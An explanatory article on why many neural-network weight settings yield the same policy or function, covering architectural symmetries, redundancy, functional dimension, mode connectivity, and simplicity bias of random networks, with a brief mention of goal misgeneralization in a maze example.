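# Many-to-one maps from policy parameters to outcomes, and how steerable behaviour arises

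## From network weights to outcomes

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers. When the network's output determines what an agent does next, the function is a policy, which gives the probability of each action for each observation. The outcome is what the policy produces in its environment, either the states the agent reaches or the reward it collects. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that adjusts the weights to increase that reward.

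Very many weight settings produce the same policy, and many policies produce the same outcome. Each of these maps is many-to-one, so its result does not determine its input. Someone who sees an agent do its task well cannot tell from that alone which policy it has, and even the whole policy would not determine the weights. Researchers study where this redundancy comes from, how large it is, and what determines which settings training finds.

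### The chain of maps

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a compact notation for the steps between weights and reward. Write w for the weights and π_w for the policy that the network computes with them, so that π_w(a|o) is the probability of action a after observation o. An episode begins in a state s₀, which the environment draws from a distribution Λ of starting states. The agent receives an observation, acts, lands in a new state, and goes on like this for at most T steps. The full record of one episode, τ = (s₀, o₀, a₁, s₁, o₁, …), is a trajectory. Policy and environment together fix how probable each trajectory is:

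q_w(τ) = Λ(s₀) p(o₀|s₀) × ∏ᵢ π_w(aᵢ|oᵢ₋₁) p(sᵢ|sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) p(oᵢ|sᵢ)

The factors written p belong to the environment, so the weights enter only through π_w. Each trajectory earns a return r(τ), the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The average of r(τ) over q_w is the expected return R(w). If R_max is the best expected return that any weights can achieve, the regret is G(w) = R_max − R(w), and an optimal policy has a regret of zero. The whole chain reads:

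w → π_w → q_w → R(w)

Information can be lost at every arrow. For example, suppose several people drive from the same house to the same office. One navigates by street names and another by landmarks, but they would make the same turn at every junction, so they have the same policy even though they think differently. A third would turn differently on a side street that none of them ever reaches, so this driver has a different policy but follows the same trajectory. A fourth takes the river road and arrives at the same minute as the others, so the trajectory differs but the outcome is the same.

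In trained networks too, different weights can produce the same behaviour. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, computed an optimal policy for a formal model of an environment and then trained several networks, each from a different random start, to copy its action in every state. They compared the networks by building each one's complete chain of reachable states and transition probabilities. A few episodes would not have been enough, because in a random environment the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time. Some networks with identical chains still relied on different input features, as measured by how strongly a small change in each feature moved the output. Gross and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar case of a task with several optimal policies, which usually visit different states or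 take different actions. The chain leaves out unreachable states, so two policies that agree on all of q_w can still act differently in a situation that neither has yet met.

The last map discards the most information, because it turns a distribution over trajectories into one number. Elliott and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid with 11 × 11 open cells. The mouse earns a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by the number of steps it took. If the cheese is three columns and two rows away, ten shortest paths lead to it, and all earn the same reward. A policy can also mix the ten in any proportion, so the optimal policies form a continuum.

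Weights can be equivalent in a strict or a looser sense. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses the strict sense, in which two weight settings are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. The functional equivalence class of a setting w is the set of all settings equivalent to it. Some of this redundancy is built into the architecture, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections generally leaves the function unchanged. In the looser sense, two settings are equivalent if they give the same output on a stated set of inputs, such as the training data or the observations that actually occur. These looser classes are larger and include settings that give different outputs on inputs outside that set.

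### A policy with two weights

A policy with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show how different weights can produce the same behaviour. An agent on a line steps right with probability sigmoid(ab) and otherwise steps left. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is S-shaped and turns any number into a probability. The policy depends only on the product ab, so the settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3), which all have the product 6, give the same policy.

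In a plane with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the settings with a given nonzero product c form the hyperbola b = c/a, which has two separate branches. The branches lie in the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane when c is positive, and in the other two quarters when c is negative. Each probability of stepping right other than one half has its own hyperbola. A probability of one half requires ab = 0, so its settings form two straight lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

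At almost every point of the plane, the weights can move in only one direction, along the curve, without changing the policy. At the crossing, which is at the origin, there are two such directions, and the set of equivalent weights is no longer a smooth curve. In the literature, degeneracy refers to directions in which the loss or the behaviour does not change. The origin is the most degenerate point in this example.

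Larger networks contain the same shape in more dimensions. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) treats a network with two layers of weights, the matrices U and V, whose output depends on the weights only through their product UV. Multiplying V by any invertible matrix g and U by the inverse of g leaves the product unchanged, so each best setting lies in a valley of equally good ones. With one weight per layer, g is an ordinary number, and the operation moves (a, b) along its hyperbola, or to the other branch if g is negative.

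### Volume, basins and the posterior

The volume of a behaviour is the share of weight space that produces it, under a stated distribution such as the one used to initialise training. For a policy with continuous probabilities, the definition also needs a tolerance, because the weights that give exactly the same policy can form a curve, such as a hyperbola, which has no area. Including weights that give *nearly* the same policy widens the curve into a band with measurable area.

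The usual measure of "nearly the same" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all results x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric. If policy P steps right half the time and policy Q does so nine times in ten, the divergence from P to Q is about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the divergence from Q to P is about 0.37 nats.

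Scherlis and Belrose (2025) combine these ideas in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a network's trained weights, move outward along straight lines until the KL divergence from the original network passes a threshold, and estimate the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to the region inside. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, and a threshold of 0.01 nats, they estimated a probability of about 10 to the power of minus 360 million. This covers only one neighbourhood, so equivalent settings elsewhere in weight space would add to the total for the behaviour. The estimator is also far more likely to come out too low than too high. Still, the estimate gives an idea of the scale and shows why researchers compare the logarithms of volumes.

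Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The algorithm computes the direction in weight space in which the loss (the number training is meant to lower) falls fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of data. In reinforcement learning, the regret can serve as the loss, with the agent's own trajectories as the data.

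"Basin" can mean either the region around a solution where the loss stays below some cutoff, or all the starting points from which gradient descent reaches that region. "Basin of attraction" is a clearer name for the second. The two need not be similar in size.

The Bayesian posterior probability of a weight setting w is its prior probability multiplied by exp(−L(w)), where L(w) is the total loss on the data, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all settings sum to one. Two settings with equal loss are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Therefore, among settings that fit the data equally well, the posterior probability of a behaviour is proportional to its prior volume.

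### What selects among equally good weights

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) starts from the fact that countless settings of a large network's weights bring the training loss to zero. Only some of these networks do well on new data, yet SGD routinely finds ones that do. The same puzzle arises when networks are trained on reward. If countless settings of the weights earn the same reward, what determines which one training finds?

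Volume could explain why training finds networks that generalize well. The volume hypothesis holds that these networks fill most of the low-loss part of weight space. If so, almost any method that reaches low loss will end at one of them. In the picture Scherlis and Belrose favour, the optimizer only has to reduce the loss without much bias toward particular solutions, because the architecture already makes simple functions abundant.

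Another possible explanation is the local shape of the loss. Two solutions may have the same minimum loss, but the loss may rise steeply in every direction around one and stay almost flat in many directions around the other. As the tolerance for extra loss tightens, the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks faster around the steep solution. Singular learning theory, the theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different weights can produce the same function, uses the rate of this shrinkage as a measure of complexity. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain in *You Are What You Eat* that when data are scarce, a simple solution with a somewhat higher loss can have more posterior probability than a complex one with a lower loss.

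The remaining candidate is the optimizer's path. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook case of a linear model with more weights than data points, trained by least squares with gradient descent starting from zero. In the limit of tiny steps, training always ends at the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the one closest to the origin. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one data point on which both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, so neither the loss nor the amount of data determines which pair training reaches. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, that solution predicts 1, while (2, 0), which fits the data point equally well, predicts 2.

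The starting point also affects where the two-weight policy ends up. Suppose the loss depends only on ab and is lowest at ab = 5. The slope with respect to a is then proportional to b, and the slope with respect to b is proportional to a, with the same factor, so a² − b² stays constant while the weights descend in tiny steps. A run that starts at (1.5, 0) therefore ends at (2.5, 2), and one that starts at (0, 1.5) ends at (2, 2.5). Zhao and colleagues derive such conserved quantities for much larger families of networks, and conclude that with common initialization methods this kind of descent explores only a small part of the valley of best solutions. Both end points in the toy case are the same policy, so no observer of the agent could tell them apart, whereas in the linear model the path determined which function the model learned.

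The candidates are compatible. Local shape partly reflects the volume close to a solution, and which influence dominates can depend on the network. For example, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for matrix factorization, the volume hypothesis fails when a network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when it is deep enough relative to its width.

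A goal-directed policy is one that is well described as choosing actions because they lead to some outcome, and reward alone may not determine which outcome that is. As long as the cheese is always in the top-left corner, a mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner earn the same return. Whatever selects between them determines whether the result is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that performance tests alone cannot assure us how a network will behave in new settings, and that we have to study its internal structure.

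*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. This sensitivity affects when someone could intervene. If it is high, the results of an inspection or correction halfway through training have a good chance of still holding for the finished model. If it is low, later training may erase the early structure, so forecasts have to be based on which solutions training favours overall, regardless of the order in which the network learns things. The post doesn't settle which case describes current training, and the answer probably differs between training processes.

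Steerable policies depend more directly on the selection. A policy is steerable if changing a few numbers (an input, some of the network's internal activations, or some weights) redirects its outcome without making it less competent. Equivalent weights can respond differently to the same change. For example, the three earlier settings with the product 6 all give the same policy, but adding 1 to the weight a affects them differently. The setting (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), with a product of 9, and (1, 6) becomes (2, 6), with a product of 12, so both agents step right more often than before. But (−2, −3) becomes (−1, −3), with a product of 3, so that agent steps right less often.

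## Why many weight settings compute the same function

### Symmetries of the architecture

Between its input and its output, a network computes intermediate numbers in layers of hidden units. Farrugia-Roberts studies one of the simplest cases, with one input x, one output and a single layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h)

Unit i has an incoming weight bᵢ, a bias cᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. The S-shaped function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The network adds up the units' contributions, so swapping two units along with all their weights leaves f unchanged. Reversing the signs of a unit's three weights also leaves f unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel. There are h! = 1 × 2 × … × h ways to order h hidden units, and each unit has two possible signs, so a typical function has h! × 2^h equivalent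 settings. For a network with ten hidden units, which has 31 weights, this is 10! × 2^10 = 3,715,891,200 settings.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the swaps in 1990. Two years later Héctor Sussmann proved that only swaps and sign changes produce equivalent weights in this kind of network, provided that no unit is redundant. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), Fefferman and Markel extended the result to networks with several hidden layers, provided that the weights avoid certain coincidences, such as two biases in the same layer having the same absolute value.

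The number of orderings grows quickly. For three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put it at 10^3498 in *Git Re-Basin*, while the observable universe has at most about 10^82 atoms. But these copies don't help explain which function training finds. Every function that needs all the hidden units has the same number of copies, and common initialization methods make each copy equally likely, so the copies don't change the relative volumes of these functions.

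Other symmetries are continuous. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), in place of tanh. If the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU unit double, its output doubles, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works the same way, so each hidden unit adds one direction in which the weights can move without changing the function.

Attention heads have many more such directions. These heads determine how much each position in a text draws on the others in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. A head computes its scores from a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which affect the scores only through the product of W_Q and the transpose of W_K. As Zhao, Walters and Yu explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), one can therefore multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix g and cancel it in the other, as with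 U and V in the earlier two-layer example. The head's value and output matrices have the same freedom. For *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type language models whose heads each work in 64 dimensions. In these models, g has 64 × 64 = 4,096 adjustable entries, so the two pairs of matrices give each head 8,192 free directions, one for every sixteen of its 131,072 weights.

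### Redundant units

Sussmann's theorem does not cover networks whose function a smaller network could also compute. Farrugia-Roberts lists four ways this happens: a unit's outgoing weight is zero; a unit's incoming weight is zero, so it only adds a constant; two units have the same incoming weight and bias; or one unit's incoming weight and bias are the negatives of another's.

Suppose two tanh units both have an incoming weight of 2 and a bias of 1, and together compute 3 tanh(2x + 1). Their outgoing weights only need to sum to 3, so (1, 2), (3, 0) and (5, −2) all give the same function, and the equivalent settings form a line. At (3, 0) the second unit contributes nothing, so its incoming weight and bias can take any values.

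This freedom connects settings that would otherwise be isolated. For example, if the first unit has an outgoing weight of 3 and the second has an outgoing weight of 0, the second unit's incoming weight and bias can take any values. Changing them to 2 and 1, to match the first unit, leaves the function the same. So does gradually shifting the outgoing weight from the first unit to the second, after which the units have swapped roles. Farrugia-Roberts proves that whenever a network of this kind has a redundant unit, all its equivalent settings form one connected set. If half the units would be enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalent settings.

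A random draw of the weights has zero probability of being exactly redundant, but redundant settings still matter because nearby weights compute nearly the same function and because training doesn't draw weights at random. Redundancy also gives some functions more settings than others, unlike swaps and sign changes. In a network with ten units, a function that needs all ten has only isolated settings, while one that needs three can leave seven units with an outgoing weight of zero. Each of those seven units has two other parameters that can take any value, which gives 14 free directions. A larger region of weight settings therefore computes the simpler function, or nearly does. The local learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, measures this kind of difference.

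In ReLU networks, redundancy isn't confined to rare settings. If the number entering a ReLU unit is well below zero for every possible input, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights have no effect. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe three further mechanisms:

- Two units in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
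- A later layer outputs zero over a whole region of inputs and so erases the detail that earlier layers computed there.
- The outputs of a layer all lie in a flat slice of the available space, which leaves some of the next layer's weights undetermined.

Their list is partial. For shallow networks, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a full one.

### Functional dimension

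One way to measure this total redundancy is to count the independent directions in weight space that change the function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gave the first careful definition of this number, called the functional dimension. It counts first-order changes, meaning those that appear in the derivative.

In the two-weight policy from the previous section, which steps right with probability sigmoid(ab), the derivative of ab is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. At (1, 0), a small change in b alters the policy, so the functional dimension is 1. At (0, 0), both derivatives are zero, so the functional dimension is 0. The policy steps right exactly half the time at both settings. Grigsby and colleagues show that the functional dimension of ReLU networks also varies across weight space, and can differ even between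 two settings that compute the same function.

Researchers estimate it by feeding the network many inputs, computing the derivative of every output with respect to every weight, and finding the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. In a ReLU network, the rank can't exceed the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has its own rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

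Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick made this estimate for 5,000 random settings of each of several small architectures. In networks of depth four, 25% of the settings reached the maximum when the layers had 5 units, 48% with 10 units and 66% with 15. At depth six the shares were only 1%, 3% and 5%. The number of inputs grew with the width in these runs. When it stayed at five, wider layers made the maximum slightly less common. The true shares could be somewhat higher than these estimates, but not lower, because a finite sample of inputs may miss a direction. The networks were tiny and untrained, but the results show that redundancy beyond swaps and rescalings is common and depends heavily on depth.

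### Redundancy on the data

Even more weight settings are equivalent if they only have to agree on the training data. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it can take any values without changing the outputs on those images.

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this with the batch functional dimension, which counts the directions of weight change that alter the outputs on a given set of inputs. They trained a network with 25,720 weights and 90 hidden units on 6,000 images of handwritten digits. The maximum count was 25,630, the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. On images of random noise, the count started at this maximum and was still 24,769 after 3,000 passes through the training data. On the training images, it fell throughout training, even after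 the network was classifying all of them correctly.

The count falls because the training images are too alike. There are enough of them, since 6,000 images with ten outputs each supply more than enough numbers to reach the maximum. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong noise to the images, the count after training came close to the maximum. Replacing some of the correct labels with random ones also raised the count, most clearly in wider networks, which suggests that it partly reflects how complicated the network's learned function is.

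Exact symmetries, such as swapping or rescaling units, never change what an agent does, but weight settings that agree only on the training data can include policies with different goals. This second kind of redundancy therefore matters more when asking which policy results from training.

Researchers can now search for such transformations automatically. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) built a method that learns symmetries, including ones that hold only for a given batch of data. They found symmetries in several kinds of network, including pretrained transformers.

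### Why flatness is not a property of behaviour

According to a long-standing idea, solutions in flat parts of the loss generalize better than solutions in sharp parts because one can specify their weights less precisely. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction.

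Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the rescaling of ReLU units to argue against the idea that flat minima generalize better. For example, a ReLU unit with no bias, a positive incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b has squared error (ab − 1)² on a single data point whose input and correct output are both 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly and give the same output on every input. But the largest curvature at a perfect fit is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily high, as long as the Hessian there isn't zero.

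Measuring the size of the flat region instead doesn't solve the problem. They also prove that the connected region of low loss around every such minimum has infinite volume, because it stretches endlessly along the rescaling curve, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. This is a good reason to define volume under a stated distribution, such as an initialization distribution, which keeps the total finite by giving very large weights a tiny probability.

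The argument shows that the same function can have any sharpness. But Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp minima by hand, so sharpness may still be informative among the solutions that training reaches. Anyone who uses curvature to compare two trained networks has to rule out that the difference comes only from scale, which is hard. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change measures that correct for simpler rescalings. The batch functional dimension avoids this problem because neither swaps nor rescalings affect it.

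### Joining separately trained networks

Symmetries also allow networks that behave alike to have very different weights. In the two-weight policy, the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both step right more than 99% of the time, but their average, (0, 0), does so only half the time. For the same reason, averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one. Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, which is roughly the largest rise in loss, relative to the two networks' own losses, along the straight line between their weights. Two networks with a barrier of about zero are called linearly mode connected.

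Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the order of the units accounts for the barriers between most networks trained with SGD. To test this, Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, then reordered the units in the second network so that each lined up with a similar unit in the first. The barrier disappeared for simple networks trained on handwritten digits. It also disappeared for very wide versions of a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

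The method did not remove the barrier between ResNets of ordinary width, and on the much larger ImageNet dataset it reduced the barrier by only 67%. It also failed on networks early in training, and the paper constructs a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the successes needed layer normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer, and networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual, though later work removed the need for layer normalization. However, failing to find a matching order is weak evidence that none exists, because finding the best order is computationally intractable and the algorithms only approximate it.

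Transformers need more than reordering. Theus and colleagues also allowed rotations of the residual stream, the shared set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. They searched for the transformations that minimized the loss of a blend of the two networks. For image transformers on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.69, which is large given that guessing among the ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. Reordering alone lowered the barrier to 0.45, and adding rotations lowered it to 0.00. For small GPT-2 models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 1.58 with reordering and to 0.41 with rotations. All these models had only six layers, and the language models kept a clear barrier. The results still fit the wider pattern that *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes, in which straight-line connections typically fail between raw weights but often appear after a correction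 for symmetries.

For linear networks, which have no tanh or ReLU, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that any two perfect solutions can be connected by a path of perfect solutions after a suitable reordering of the hidden units, provided the weight matrices are invertible and the hidden layers have at least two units. The path may be curved.

The joined networks may still not be equivalent. Researchers compute the barrier on test data that resemble the training data, so a barrier of zero shows only that every blend does well on such data. A network that steers a mouse to the cheese and one that steers it to the corner could have no barrier between them on mazes with the cheese in the corner, yet steer it to different places when the cheese is elsewhere.

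## What functions and policies random weights produce

Redundancy gives some functions far more weight settings than others. Suppose the two-weight policy, which steps right with probability sigmoid(ab), has weights a and b drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The product ab lies within ε of zero with probability ε(1 + ln(1/ε)), which is about 0.056 for ε = 0.01. At any nonzero value c in its range, the product has probability density ½ ln(1/|c|), so it lies within 0.01 of one half with probability about 0.007.

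The band around the two axes covers about eight times as much of the square as the strips around the hyperbola. A random draw is therefore about eight times as likely to give an agent that steps left and right almost equally often as one that steps right about 62% of the time.

### Counting functions

Nobody can do this calculation for a network with thousands of weights, but researchers can draw the weights at random many times and count how often each function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. Each input is either 0 or 1, as is the output, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs. A string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination, describes the whole function.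 There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them.

P(f) is the probability that a random draw of the weights gives the function f, or equivalently the volume of f under the distribution used for the draw. The experiment used between ten million and ten billion draws for each weight distribution, and some functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), so the most common one made up roughly 1% of draws. The choice of weight distribution made very little difference.

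If the same formula holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws provide almost no information about functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which splits the string of a function's outputs into pieces that have not appeared earlier and counts them, so a repetitive string gives a low count. The count depends somewhat on the order of the inputs, but P(f) also fell as other measures of complexity rose, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for f.

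Counting doesn't work for larger networks, because the same function hardly ever appears twice. For a four-layer image network and 1,000 photographs, the paper instead approximated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that very wide networks approach. Again, the more probable labellings of the photographs were simpler.

### The bound and its conditions

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had already derived a general limit on such probabilities. Applied to networks, it reads:

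P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

K(f) is the approximate description length of f. The exact length, called Kolmogorov complexity, is that of the shortest program that prints f. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers use an approximation such as the Lempel–Ziv measure. The constants a and b depend on the network and the approximation, but not on f. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of description lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 1,024.

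The bound comes from an argument about codes. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, see how often each output occurs, and give the frequent outputs short code words. An output with probability P needs a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits, so an output with probability 1/8 needs about three bits. The code word and a description of the map together specify the output. If the map has a short description, K therefore can't be much larger than log₂(1/P), so P can't be much larger than 2^(−K).

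Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions under which a map can be expected to show this pattern:

- The map has a short description compared with a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have more inputs than others.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The outputs are not mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which have a short description that compression algorithms fail to find.

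They argue that the map from weights to functions meets all five conditions, though they consider the fifth the least understood. Describing the map takes only the architecture and the instruction to evaluate the network on every input. But the conditions don't guarantee a bias. The code argument only implies that if some outputs are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple.

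The argument also doesn't work in reverse, which is why the bound is only an upper bound. A function can have a short description that has nothing to do with the network, so we can't infer from the description how many weight settings produce the function. For example, "exactly one of the two inputs is 1" is a very simple function, but it has probability zero for a perceptron (a network with no hidden layer) because no weights can produce it.

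*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) examines outputs that are simple but rare. In one map, from RNA sequences to folded shapes, two shapes had the same estimated complexity but differed in probability by a factor of 560. Outputs far below the bound come only from unusually regular inputs. Since few inputs are that regular, outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, this is about 0.2%. Most random draws therefore give a function close to the bound, even though many functions lie far below it.

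### A bias that can be proved

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved the bias directly for the perceptron in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Their perceptron has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Let t be the number of input combinations, out of 2^n, for which the output is 1. They proved that if each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the other weights are, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

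One can check this by hand with two inputs. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2. The output is 1 for three of the four possible inputs if both weights are positive, for none if both are negative, for one if the weights are (+1, −2), and for two if they are (−1, +2). The four sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different t, so each value of t has probability 1/4. The general proof also fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that every sign pattern gives a different t.

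With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, and their probabilities add up to 1/128. Many more functions have t near the middle of its range, so each of them is much less likely on average. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the function that always outputs 0 would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39.

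The theorem concerns only the balance between zeros and ones. In a sample of 100 million draws, Mingard and colleagues also found that among functions with the same t, those with simpler strings appeared more often, though the size of this effect depended on the distribution of the weights. They proved that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens the bias toward unbalanced functions. In experiments, including a threshold (a constant added to the weighted sum) also strengthened that bias.

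### Weakening the bias

ReLU networks keep much the same bias whatever the size of their random weights, so these results don't show that the bias helps networks generalize. But tanh networks with large enough initial weights enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this to vary the bias. They took ten-layer tanh networks with seven inputs and drew the weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. The preference for simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased.

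They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. When the correct function was simple, the networks with a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors on the test half than those with a standard deviation of 1. When the correct function was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

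Even the chaotic network was strongly biased towards simple functions, with its simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions can still be more likely as a group. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which happened at a standard deviation of 1. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

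Larger initial weights could also harm training in other ways. To test their explanation, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each complexity level by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that the trained networks learned. Whether gradient descent follows P(f) in general is a separate question. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also generalized worse with larger initial weights and more layers, but they were too large for the same calculation, so this evidence is less direct.

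### How the architecture sets the preferred complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many untrained architectures. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a grid of points in a square, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured each image's complexity by how rapidly its brightness varies, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

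ReLU networks with random weights produced smooth, simple images at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Width had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth, and layer normalization removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity.

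Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, using sine units with fixed frequencies and only their strengths and offsets adjustable. With random weights, its images looked like white noise. Gradient descent could still train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs. The simplicity bias therefore comes from particular design choices, and the general bound can't be used to predict how strong it will be in a given network.

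A single complexity score also does not capture some differences between architectures. ReLU and tanh networks produce visibly different patterns, and some activation functions generalized badly even after tuning had matched their complexity to the task. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that wide ReLU networks with random weights typically compute functions that barely respond to large changes in the input, so some functions that compress well are still unlikely. One example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd, because flipping any one bit changes the answer.

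The preferences carry over to trained networks. On a task of adding integers and taking the remainder, ReLU networks learned the version in which the answer changed slowly. They could fit the training data for the faster versions but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions learned all the versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier that raised the networks' preferred complexity.

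In another experiment, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour next to it predicted the correct answer during training. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest in networks biased towards intermediate complexity and fell again in those biased towards higher complexity. Simplicity bias can therefore favour a cue that the designers did not intend.

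Architecture also affects what language models produce before training. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (pieces of text) from an untrained GPT-2, with new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Switching to ReLU units made them simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex.

### Random policies on control tasks

The same method works for policies if we record each network's return instead of the function it computes. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested small untrained networks on five standard control tasks. The networks had no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers. For each architecture and task, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard normal distribution and ran each network for 20 episodes.

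In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A network with no hidden layer has only eight weights here, and more than 3% of the random draws solved the task. On average, someone guessing at random would need at most about 33 tries. The other tasks were harder, as the results for the largest architecture show:

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best random network | Score reached by the top 0.1% |
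|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
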